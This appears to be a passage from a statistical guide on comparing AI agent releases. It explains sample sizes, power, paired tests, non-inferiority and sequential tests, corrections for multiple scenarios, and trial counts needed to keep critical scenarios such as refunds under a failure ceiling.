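The usual rule is to call a gap *statistically significant* if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When two releases are equally good, this rule produces a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons, a rate called the *significance level*. A team that checks 20 scenarios this way should expect about one false alarm per release even if nothing has changed.

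*Power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists. With the conventional 80% power, the team misses one in five such differences.

The observed gap varies around the true gap, and about 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap. To meet both conventions, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors that often, so the true gap must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

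Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* turns this into a number of trials per release:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two pass rates. The first square root describes the noise if the releases were equally good, which determines the false alarm rate. The second describes the noise at their actual pass rates, which determines the miss rate. For 80% against 90%, n = (1.96 × 0.505 + 0.84 × 0.5)²/0.01, or 199 after rounding up.

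| True pass rates | Gap | Trials per release | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 40 points | 23 | 46 |
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | 82 | 164 |
| 80% and 90% | 10 points | 199 | 398 |
| 80% and 85% | 5 points | 906 | 1,812 |
| 85% and 87% | 2 points | 4,724 | 9,448 |

Because of the square-root law, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. Sabr Research checked the last row by simulating 40,000 comparisons, each with 4,724 trials per model, and the test detected the difference in 80.2% of them.

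The table assumes independent trials, so a team that repeats tasks to compare population pass rates needs more.

*AgentAssay* gives a lower figure of about 100 trials per scenario to detect a 10-point fall with 90% power. That would be right if the team already knew the old release's pass rate exactly. For a fall from a known 90% to 80%, a test that checks only for falls takes 101 trials of the new release. If the team has to measure the old release too, the same test takes 217 trials of each. *AgentAssay* estimates that even 100 trials for each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check if a complex agent run costs $5 to $15.

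The team has to choose the size of gap before it can plan the test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends choosing the smallest change that would alter the decision and writing it down before the results arrive, so that the team can't redefine a win to fit the observed gap.

### What 20 trials per release can detect

If the team runs 20 trials of each release and the old pass rate is 80%, the pass rate must fall by about 42 points, to just under 38%, before the team has an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A real improvement from 80% to 90% would produce a statistically significant result about one time in seven.

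Even if a new release never fails, the test could miss the improvement. The new release would pass all 20 trials, but the gap would be significant only if the old release failed at least four of its own. If the old release's true pass rate is 80%, it has a 59% chance of failing that many.

*AgentAssay* opens with an imagined agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the provider changed the model without notice. A team would need 47 trials on each day to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. With 20 trials on each day, the team would detect it slightly less than half the time.

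A test with 20 trials per release is therefore a reasonable check for a broken agent, such as one that can no longer connect to the order database, but it can't rank two working releases.

Even large benchmarks can fail to detect small gaps. Sabr Research calculated the smallest gap that several benchmarks can detect with 80% power when one model scores 50% and each model attempts every item once. It is 33.4 points for the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 15.2 for HumanEval, 8.8 for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 1.7 for the 14,042 questions of MMLU. These thresholds are lower for models with very high or very low scores.

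### Overlapping intervals

Two releases may really differ even if their confidence intervals overlap. Readers often take an overlap to mean there is no real difference, which *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists among common false interpretations, citing *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016).

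Suppose the old release passes 160 of 200 trials and the new one passes 178. Their 95% intervals, 74.5% to 85.5% and 84.7% to 93.3%, overlap. But the 9-point gap has a standard error of 3.6 points, so its 95% interval runs from +2 to +16 points and the difference is significant.

The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two half-widths, as though both errors were always at their worst in opposite directions. If the two pass rates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.92 times that standard error, but the gap is already significant at 2.77 times (1.96 × √2). If the intervals don't overlap, the gap is significant, but if they do, the gap may or may not be significant. The team should calculate the interval for the gap itself.

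### "Not significant" does not mean "no regression"

Suppose the results of the first example were reversed, with 18 passes for the old release and 16 for the new one. The fall of 10 points isn't significant, so the team might report that it found no regression. That would be true but misleading, because the interval runs from −32 to +12 points. Even if the new release really failed two more refunds in every ten, a test of this size would miss the fall more often than not.

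An extreme example is *CogArena* (2026), which gives AI agents psychology experiments and tests whether their choices show human patterns. In moral dilemmas, for instance, humans favor people who obey the law 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. Detecting a preference that strong takes about 50 trials, but the benchmark has six, so its documentation describes a null result as weak evidence that the agent lacks the pattern.

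*AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few trials to distinguish a real change from noise. With enough trials, even a trivial fall in the pass rate becomes statistically significant, so *AgentAssay* declares a regression only when the fall is both significant and larger than a minimum size set in advance.

A team can compare the interval for the gap with the largest fall in pass rate it would accept. If that limit is 5 points, an interval from −3 to +4 supports releasing the agent, while an interval from −32 to +12 means the team needs more trials. Non-inferiority tests formalize this comparison.

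The useful calculation is the test's power to detect the gap that the team chose in advance. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap doesn't help. As Jarmak explains, the calculated power is always low when the observed gap is small and high when it is large, so the calculation mostly repeats the significance test.

### Why significant gaps are exaggerated

Low power has a second cost. When an underpowered test does find a significant gap, the gap is usually too large.

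If the old release's true pass rate is 80% and the new release's is 90%, the true gap is 10 points. With 20 trials of each release, the smallest significant gap in favor of the new release is 20 points (16 passes against 20), so any significant gap in its favor is at least twice the true one. On average, the significant gaps are about 27 points. With 199 trials of each release, a gap of about 7 points is enough for significance, and the significant gaps average about 11 points.

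In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin define the *exaggeration ratio* as the factor by which a significant estimate overstates the true effect. It is about 2.7 with 20 trials and 1.1 with 199. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. In one of their examples, a study with 6% power described in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign. A comparison of two releases with pass rates of 85% and 87% would have similarly low power with 20 trials each.

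An exaggerated gap can also lead a team to make the next test too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* describes researchers who plan a confirmatory drug trial around an inflated first estimate and recruit far too few patients. The retail chain could make the same mistake. If the old release passes 14 of 20 trials and the new one passes 19 of 20, the gap is a significant 25 points, and by the formula, 36 trials of each release should be enough to confirm it. But if the true rates are 80% and 90%, the second test has only about 22% power. It will probably miss the improvement, and the team may wrongly conclude that there was none.

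The team can't correct an observed gap by dividing it by 2.7, because that ratio depends on the true gap, which the team doesn't know. Error Statistics' *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022), which criticizes how people use this argument, accepts that an estimate can be called exaggerated when there is good evidence of the correct value. Gelman and Carlin say that finding plausible effect sizes from outside information is the largest challenge. The team can instead run new trials of both releases and estimate the gap from those alone.

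Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent. One led by 5.4 points on a family of five tasks, mostly because of a 30-point advantage on a single task. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the lead shrank to 0.35 points and the advantage on that task disappeared.

### Choosing the best of several

Picking the highest score also exaggerates the pass rate, even without a significance test, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as quality. If a team runs 20 trials of each of eight prompts, all with a true pass rate of 80%, the highest score will average about 92%.

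*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on public leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the models. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check the method, the paper used half of a benchmark's tasks to choose the leader and the other half to measure it. Across the benchmarks studied, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it.

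The error can build up when a developer selects repeatedly. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied methods in which a language model rewrites an agent's prompts, stored skills, memories or supporting software and keeps the changes that score higher. In 16 runs of these methods on Terminal-Bench, the agents' recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues retested every version with eight trials per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2, so the recorded gains were mostly luck.

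### Runs of the whole suite

Some studies express the required sample as a number of runs of the suite. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated it from the spread they had measured between identical runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. If one agent's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the number of runs per agent for a gap of Δ is

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)².

This is the same rule of 2.8 standard errors, with a factor of 2 because both agents' scores vary. The table gives the paper's results for 5% significance and 80% power, at the smallest, median and largest observed spread.

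| True gap | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 1.5 points | Spread of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Requiring 1% significance raises the nine runs in the middle of the table to 14, and requiring 95% power instead raises them to 15. The single run in the bottom row is enough only if the team already knows the spread from earlier tests, since one run gives no estimate of it. The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Eleven of the 12 sets of ten runs were consistent with that, although only large departures from normality would show up in ten runs.

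Nine runs of 500 tasks take 4,500 trials of each agent. A smaller suite needs about as many trials, because its scores vary more. With 40 tasks of the same kind, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 110 runs, or about 4,400 trials.

With one run per agent and a spread of 1.5 points, the formula above gives a limit of about 6 points, while Sabr Research's limit for the same benchmark is 8.8 points. The limits differ partly because the assumed pass rates differ, and partly because the table from Bjarnason and colleagues applies to gaps in the fixed-suite pass rate, while Sabr Research's limit applies to gaps in the population pass rate. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on those 500 tasks without showing that it is better at fixing software in general.

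### Runs that rebuild the agent

Zeng and colleagues use "run" for something larger. They wanted to know which method of improving agents is best, so each of their runs repeats the whole improvement process and then tests the agent that comes out. Two runs of the same method can differ because the test is noisy, with variance σ², or because the process produced a better or worse agent, with variance τ². The number of runs per method is

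N = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × (τ² + σ²).

To find a realistic Δ, they surveyed 171 results in nine papers on such methods. The median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. None of the results had an error bar, and only six were averages of several runs.

The table, based on 1,030 runs of seven methods, shows how many runs it would take to detect a gap of 3.4 points. The last column shows how often a single run of each of four methods would identify the best one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

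| Benchmark | Runs per method, each agent tested once | Runs per method, each agent tested many times | Single runs identify the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

On Terminal-Bench, most of the variation comes from the test, so testing each agent repeatedly reduces the number of runs needed from 23 to 3. On ALFWorld, the agents vary more from run to run, so nine runs are still needed.

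A team choosing between two finished releases can ignore τ², because it will release one of those two agents, not a new one made by the same process. The team needs τ² to decide whether a new way of writing prompts is better than the old one. With only one prompt from each method, it couldn't tell whether the new method was better or had produced a good prompt by luck.

Comparing releases can be expensive. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how much an agent's score changed after language models revised the software around it twice. It repeated this process 27 times, at an average cost of $671 per repetition. The change in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across repetitions, so 27 repetitions could detect an average gain of about 6.5 points. Testing each version an unlimited number of times, still with 27 repetitions, would lower the detectable gain only to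 about 5.9 points. Detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 126 repetitions and cost about $85,000.

A gap far larger than the noise can also come from a faulty grader rather than a better agent. One of the improvement methods came with its own grader for SpreadsheetBench, which, unlike the benchmark's official grader, treated every spreadsheet formula as an empty cell. Zeng and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt of an agent based on GPT-5.4 nano, telling it to write values instead of formulas, and its score rose from 33.5% to 62.5%. The full improvement process reached 64.6%. With a corrected grader, the original agent scored 58.0%. Across the benchmarks where the researchers found and repaired such faults, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

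## How can two releases be compared with fewer trials?

If two releases attempt different tasks, one may score higher only because it got easier tasks. A team can remove this source of error by running both releases on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, which statisticians call *pairing*. Pairing often halves the number of trials required.

### Subtracting task by task

Suppose each release attempts the same M tasks once. For each task, the team subtracts the old release's score from the new one's. The difference is 1 if only the new release passed, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if they had the same result. The average difference is the gap between the pass rates, and its variance is

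variance of the gap = [Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 × Cov(new, old)]/M.

Var(new) and Var(old) are the variances of each release's scores across tasks. The *covariance*, Cov, is the average product of the two scores' differences from their own averages. It is positive when the releases tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Without the covariance term, the formula is the same as the one for separate samples.

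Here is an example with 200 tasks:

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 150 | 8 |
| Old release fails | 20 | 22 |

The old release passes 158 tasks (79%) and the new one 170 (85%), a gap of 6 points. The variances are 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166 and 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.128. If the team ignores the pairing, the standard error is √(0.293/200), or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval is about −1.5 to +13.5 points.

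Both releases pass the same 75% of the tasks, so the covariance is 0.75 − 0.79 × 0.85 = 0.0785. Subtracting twice the covariance from the summed variances, 0.293, leaves 0.136, and the standard error falls to √(0.136/200), or 2.6 points. The interval now runs from about +1 to +11 points and excludes zero. Without pairing, each release would need about 430 tasks to match this precision.

For pass/fail results, the variance of one difference is the share of discordant tasks (tasks that one release passes and the other fails) minus the squared gap, because the squared difference is 1 on every discordant task and 0 on every other task. Here, the variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136.

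Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to the variance of one model's scores, or about half the unpaired variance. Pairing reduces the variance further when the two versions are nearly identical. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) studies models modified to run more cheaply. Such a model typically passes about half of its test questions and disagrees with the original on about 10% of them. The unpaired standard error is then 2.2 times as large as the paired one.

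Pairing only works if the two releases face the same task. Jarmak lists the conditions that must match for coding agents, including the state of the code, the tools, the time limits and the scoring. In one of Jarmak's designs, one configuration received a transformed copy of the code and the other received the original, so the planned pairing was invalid even though the task names matched. The team also has to store the result of every task, because it can't recover the covariance from two overall pass rates.

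### The sign test and McNemar's test

If the two releases have the same population pass rate, a discordant task is equally likely to favor either one. The *sign test* therefore treats discordant tasks as tosses of a fair coin. In the example, the chance of 20 or more heads in 28 tosses is 1.8%. Doubling it to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction gives p = 0.036, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

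*McNemar's test*, published in 1947, approximates the same calculation. It divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, here (20 − 8)²/28 = 5.14. This corresponds to p = 0.023, which is somewhat too low because there are so few discordant tasks. The exact version is just as easy to run on a computer. Kübler and colleagues use it with a one-sided p-value because they only want to know whether a modified model has become worse.

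With five discordant tasks (tasks that one release passes and the other fails), the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least six, and with exactly six, all of them must favor the same release. A team that runs 20 tasks and finds only three discordant ones can't get a significant result, even if all three favor the same release.

The 172 tasks on which the releases agree don't affect the p-value. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend dropping tasks on which the releases are unlikely to differ, and they cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions. This could greatly reduce the number of trials needed for agents too. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an unchanged coding agent eight times on 128 tasks. It failed 83 tasks in every run and solved 10 in every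 run, so all of the run-to-run noise came from the other 35.

But it is risky to drop a task just because past releases got the same result on it. If a new prompt breaks the agent's identity check, the failures will show up on refund tasks that the old release always passed. Tasks that every release fails are safer to remove, though the team would then miss any improvement on them.

A single discordant task is weak evidence that the releases differ on that task. If both have an 80% chance of passing it, they will disagree on it 32% of the time. The sign test accounts for this because such disagreements are equally likely to favor either release.

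### Repeated trials

Pairing cancels the difficulty that the releases share but not the luck of individual trials, because each release's trials are independent of the other's. If each release attempts each task N times, Miller's formula for the variance of the gap becomes

(ω² + W_old/N + W_new/N)/M.

W is the within-task variance of each release, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the releases. If the new release were better by the same amount on every task, ω² would be zero, and the team could make the error as small as it liked with enough repeats. Repeats therefore help more in comparing two releases than in measuring one.

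Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval for the gap to be significant without pairing or repeats. Using either one lowers the threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point. With one attempt per task, the paired gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each version's results over five successive stages of its training raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

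In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one trial per question to ten lowers the detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 points because he uses ω² = 1/9, but the correlation of 0.5 he assumes between the two models' true pass rates gives ω² = 1/12.

The best number of repeats also rises. The formula for a single release still applies, with ω² in place of the between-task variance:

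N = √((cost of a task/cost of a trial) × (W/ω²)).

Suppose both variances are 0.08 for each release and a new task costs as much as 20 trials. The best number of trials per task was four or five for measuring one release. For comparing two releases whose true pass rates have a correlation of 0.9, ω² is 2 × 0.08 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.016, and the best number is 10 trials per task for each release.

To get the standard error from real results, the team averages each release's trials on each task, takes the difference between the two averages, and divides the standard deviation of the M differences by √M. It should not treat each trial as a separate pair. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran several AI code-review systems three times on each of eight pieces of code with a planted defect. One system found the defect in 22 of 24 trials and another in 14, which gives p = 0.017 if the trials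 are all independent. The better system was ahead on five pieces of code and behind on none, so p rises to 0.0625 when the comparison is made by piece of code. The same change raised p from 0.019 to 0.109 in a second comparison.

### Which error belongs to the banking result?

Milletarì and Kundu tested a language model on Thinkingbox's 104 banking tasks before and after additional training. The pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The 14.5-point gain has a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with √(3.0² + 3.4²), or 4.5 points, without pairing.

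Pairing could explain the reduction, but the published figures suggest another reason. For each version, the between-task variance B and the within-task variance W add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.250 before training. The squared standard error times the number of tasks is B + W/N, here 104 × 0.030² = 0.094. Li and colleagues ran 20 trials per task, so the difference between those figures, 0.156, is 19/20 of W. That makes W about 0.164 before training, and the same steps give 0.120 after it. Run-to-run noise alone would then give the gap a standard error of

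√((0.164 + 0.120)/(20 × 104)) = 1.17 points.

This matches the reported 1.2, and the same calculation reproduces the errors in the other four lines of business. The 1.2 therefore seems to be the error for the fixed suite, which leaves out ω², while the 3.0 and 3.4 beside it are errors for the population.

The population error of the gap depends on how strongly the tasks' pass rates before and after training are correlated. It would be about 1.9 points at a correlation of 0.9 and 3.3 points at 0.5. The banking improvement is more than four standard errors either way, so it is not in doubt, but its 95% interval could be as wide as 8 to 21 points instead of 12 to 17.

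The distinction matters more for the retail result, where the gain of 3.9 points is almost five times its reported standard error of 0.8. If the correlation were 0.9, the population error would be about 2.0 points, and the gain would be borderline significant.

### Showing that a release is no worse

Many releases aim to make an agent cheaper or faster, and the team only needs to know that accuracy hasn't fallen much. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether the data rule out a fall larger than a stated margin, m.

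The team subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed gap to get a one-sided 95% lower bound. The new release passes if this bound is above −m. Suppose only the old release solves 14 of 200 tasks, and only the new one solves another 14. The gap is zero, the paired standard error is 2.6 points and the lower bound is −4.4 points. The new release passes with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2.

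Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of tasks. If d is the share of discordant tasks and the releases are truly equal, 80% power takes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m².

| Margin | 5% discordant | 14% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 124 | 347 | 742 |
| 3 points | 344 | 962 | 2,061 |
| 2 points | 773 | 2,164 | 4,637 |
| 1 point | 3,092 | 8,656 | 18,548 |

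The 14% column uses the typical rate Singh found between compressed and original models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With a 2-point margin, an unpaired test would need 7,727 questions, compared with 2,164 for a paired test.

Singh presents these numbers as the requirement for an *equivalence* test, which must rule out a rise as well as a fall. They would give that test only about 60% power, and reaching 80% with a 2-point margin takes 2,998 tasks. The numbers are correct for a non-inferiority test, which is usually what a team needs when it replaces one release with another.

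The table also assumes that the true gap is zero. If the margin is 2 points and the new release is actually 1 point worse, it is only 1 point from the limit, so the test needs roughly the number of tasks in the 1-point row. If the new release is 1 point better, the test needs roughly the number in the 3-point row.

The discordance rate can't fall below 2W, the share of tasks on which even two copies of the same release disagree because chance affects each trial. The banking model before training would disagree with itself on about 33% of its tasks. Repeating trials then reduces the number of tasks needed, since ω² + 2W/N replaces d. If a release is unchanged, so that ω² is zero, five trials on each of 433 tasks give the same precision as one trial on each of 2,164.

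Teams have to choose the margin before they see the results, but few developers seem to. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

Two releases with equal scores can still behave differently. Of 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, 145 had identical scores, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. A new release can pass a non-inferiority test on its average score while failing requests that the old one handled, so the team should also read through the tasks that only the old release passed.

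### Stopping early

Checking the p-value as results arrive and stopping once it falls below 0.05 may save trials, but it makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance for one. If two equally good releases reach 28 discordant tasks, a single sign test at the end gives a false alarm 3.6% of the time. Testing after every discordant task and stopping at the first significant result raises that to 12.7%. With no limit on the number of tasks, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

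A *sequential test* allows for repeated checks. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use one that works like a series of bets. A simple version, with no margin, goes as follows:

- Start with a stake of 1 and run the tasks in random order.
- Multiply the stake by 1.5 when only the new release passes a task, and by 0.5 when only the old one does. Leave it alone when they agree.
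- Stop and declare the new release better if the stake reaches 20.

If the releases are equally good, both multipliers are equally likely and their average is 1, so the bets are fair. A bettor who stops when the stake reaches 20 therefore can't finish with more than 1 on average. A chance above 5% of reaching 20 would push that average above 1, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

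In the earlier example, 20 wins and 8 losses leave the stake at 1.5²⁰ × 0.5⁸, or about 13. Unless the stake reached 20 along the way, the team has to continue, although a single one-sided sign test planned for that point would have given p = 0.018. This method requires stronger evidence because it lets the team stop at any time. Two more wins in a row would raise the stake above 20, and the team could stop.

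The rule saves more trials when the difference between the releases is larger. If the new release wins 71% of discordant tasks, as in the example, the rule needs about 35 discordant tasks on average, or about 250 tasks in total when 14% are discordant. If the new release wins 90%, the rule needs only about 11 discordant tasks. This version detects only improvements. The team can swap the multipliers to look for a regression instead, or look for both at once by raising each threshold to 40.

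### Many scenarios

If a team tests 20 unchanged scenarios and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Milletarì and Kundu also tested single tasks this way and found 10 significant changes among 98 retail tasks. Chance alone could account for about half of those changes.

The simplest correction, *Bonferroni's*, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 scenarios, each p-value must fall below 0.0025, which requires at least ten discordant tasks in the same direction instead of six. Keeping 80% power requires about 1.9 times as many tasks per scenario.

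*Holm's method* is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Kwon applied it to four comparisons, and none remained significant. The smallest p-value became 0.25, and even without the adjustment for repeated trials it would have been 0.068.

These corrections protect a team from announcing changes that didn't happen. They also make real regressions harder to detect, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a release is safe to ship. A team can instead require the release to pass a non-inferiority test in every scenario, which needs no correction. If the release is worse in refunds than the margin allows, it can be approved only if the refund test wrongly passes it, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

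A good release also has to pass every test. With 80% power in each of 20 scenarios, an unchanged release would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. For it to pass all of them 80% of the time, each scenario needs nearly 99% power, which takes 2.5 times as many tasks. Pooling the scenarios into one test would take fewer tasks, but better answers about opening hours could then hide worse handling of refunds.

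### Successive releases

Errors also build up from release to release. Gao and colleagues had language models propose changes to an agent's prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. When the agent kept every change that scored higher on a sample of tasks, 46% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. With their sequential test, TRUST, the share was 3%.

The tradeoff was that TRUST rejected more good changes. It accepted between 11% and 21% of the real improvements, depending on the benchmark and model, while the simple rule accepted between 38% and 60%. The average final gains were close, at 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the simple rule. Gao and colleagues also tried two stricter methods, which limit the chance of even one false acceptance over all 30 rounds. These gave up much more of the possible gain, since one never accepted a change and the other accepted three across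 all of its runs.

TRUST instead limits the expected *share* of accepted changes that are harmful. Its formal guarantee was loose in these experiments, allowing up to 30% of accepted changes to make the agent at least 10 points worse, but the measured results were far better.

Confirming each promising change on new tasks is a protection that takes fewer trials. Nguyen tested three changes to a coding agent, which led by 1.0 to 6.2 points in initial tests. Nguyen then tested each change once more on new tasks, under a rule fixed in advance. Two of the gains became slight losses. The third gain was 4.1 points, but its one-sided p-value of 0.04 was above the required 0.025, so none of the three passed.

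Non-inferiority tests can allow a gradual decline. If each release may be up to 2 points worse than the one before, the pass rate could fall by almost 20 points over ten releases without any of them failing its test. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older release, as well as with the current one, would reveal the decline.

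## Why do critical scenarios need more tasks and trials?

The usual formula for precision often gives a critical scenario fewer trials than a peripheral one. The variance of a trial is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%. Critical scenarios tend to have higher pass rates because teams tend to work hardest where failures do the most harm. In the retail chain's invented figures, the agent passes 98% of refunds and 95% of questions about opening hours. Measuring each pass rate to within 3 points takes 84 refund trials and 203 opening-hours trials. If the agent passed only 80% of the opening-hours questions, that scenario would need 683 trials.

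An error of 3 points matters much more for refunds than for opening hours. One extra point on the refund failure rate costs the chain 200 per 1,000 customer requests, while one extra point on the opening-hours failure rate costs 6. A half-width of 3 points therefore leaves the cost per 1,000 requests uncertain by plus or minus 600 for refunds and 18 for opening hours.

### What makes a scenario need more trials

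Critical scenarios need more trials mainly because a team tolerates fewer failures in them. A scenario's *failure ceiling* is the highest failure rate the team will accept. Suppose the chain sets ceilings of 20% for opening hours, 5% for order changes and 1% for refunds. Even if all 84 refund trials passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.5%, so the team couldn't approve the agent.

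Costly failures justify a low ceiling on the failure rate. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology include a guideline by the software engineer John Musa in which the acceptable failure rate falls from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ as the cost of a failure rises from $100 to $1,000, so the expected loss stays the same. For failures that could kill someone, the acceptable rate is 10⁻⁶ or lower.

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, use the cost of failure more directly. They study self-driving cars and calculate the risk from a critical situation, such as a burst tire, by multiplying the probability of failure, the likelihood of the situation and the severity of the accident. After t tests without a failure, they estimate the probability of failure as 1/(2 + t). If the chain's agent has passed all 14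 trials in each scenario, the expected loss per 1,000 requests under this method is 1,250 for refunds and 37.5 for opening hours. One more pass would lower the refund figure by about 74 and the opening-hours figure by about 2. But a pass lowers the estimate, not the agent's actual failure rate, so another trial is useful only if its result could change what the team does.

Some teams also test refunds more because poor results on refunds alone can block a release. This is a good reason to give refunds a separate sample. If a team divides 400 trials by frequency of use, only 40 are refunds, and even if all 40 pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 7.2%. The 240 trials on opening hours provide no evidence about refunds. However, the same argument applies to any scenario that can block a release, whatever its ceiling.

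An overall average can also hide a serious problem with refunds, and comparing refund results separately may reveal it with fewer trials. If refund failures rise from 2% to 10%, detecting the resulting 0.8-point fall in the overall pass rate with 80% power would take about 11,200 trials of each release. Detecting the change from refund results alone would take about 140 refund trials of each release.

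It takes many trials to show that a good agent meets a low limit on its failure rate, but rejecting a bad agent usually takes few. If an agent fails 20% of refunds, it takes five trials on average to see the first failure, and a team that requires a batch with no failures can stop testing at that point.

### From a failure ceiling to a number of trials

To approve an agent at 95% confidence, the team needs the upper bound on its failure rate to be no higher than the ceiling. For a clean batch, the number of trials comes from the zero-failure formula, n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − c), where c is the ceiling. If the team allows one failure, it needs the smallest n for which

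(1 − c)ⁿ + n × c × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The left side is the chance that an agent exactly at the ceiling fails at most once.

| Scenario | Ceiling | Trials, no failures allowed | Trials, one allowed | Trials, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Order changes | 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Refunds | 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Refunds need about 21 times as many trials as opening hours, although the precision formula gave refunds fewer. If each run costs $5 to $15, as *AgentAssay* estimates for complex agents, 299 trials cost about $1,500 to $4,500.

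The team has to choose a column before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials but will extend the test to 473 if it sees one failure, and pass the agent if there are no more. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would then have two chances to pass, and its probability of approval would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

### The cost to good agents

These tests protect customers from bad agents, but they also reject many good ones. An agent that fails 0.2% of refunds, a fifth of the rate the ceiling allows, has only about a 55% chance (0.998²⁹⁹) of passing 299 trials in a row.

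| True failure rate | Passes 299 trials, no failures | Passes 473 trials, at most one failure | Passes 628 trials, at most two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Allowing a few failures in a longer test helps the agent that fails 0.2% of the time. It does much less for an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, which meets the ceiling but would usually fail all three tests. In practice, an agent's failure rate has to be several times lower than the ceiling for it to have a good chance of approval.

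This is a strong argument against strict tests when a new release would replace an old one. If the old release fails 2% of refunds and the new one fails 0.5%, a 299-trial test will probably block the new release and leave customers with the worse agent. The team should compare the two releases directly and use the ceiling test only to decide whether any agent should handle refunds.

A team can also reduce the harm from each failure, for example by having a member of staff approve every large refund. It can then justify a higher ceiling on the failure rate. With a ceiling of 5%, it would need 59 trials without a failure instead of 299.

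When the maximum acceptable failure rate is very low, such safeguards are the only realistic option. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, lists the assessment of ultra-high reliability among the practical limitations of testing.

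### Why the trials need different tasks

If the agent refunds the same credit-card purchase 299 times in a row, the team learns nothing about how it handles gift cards, partial returns or expired return windows.

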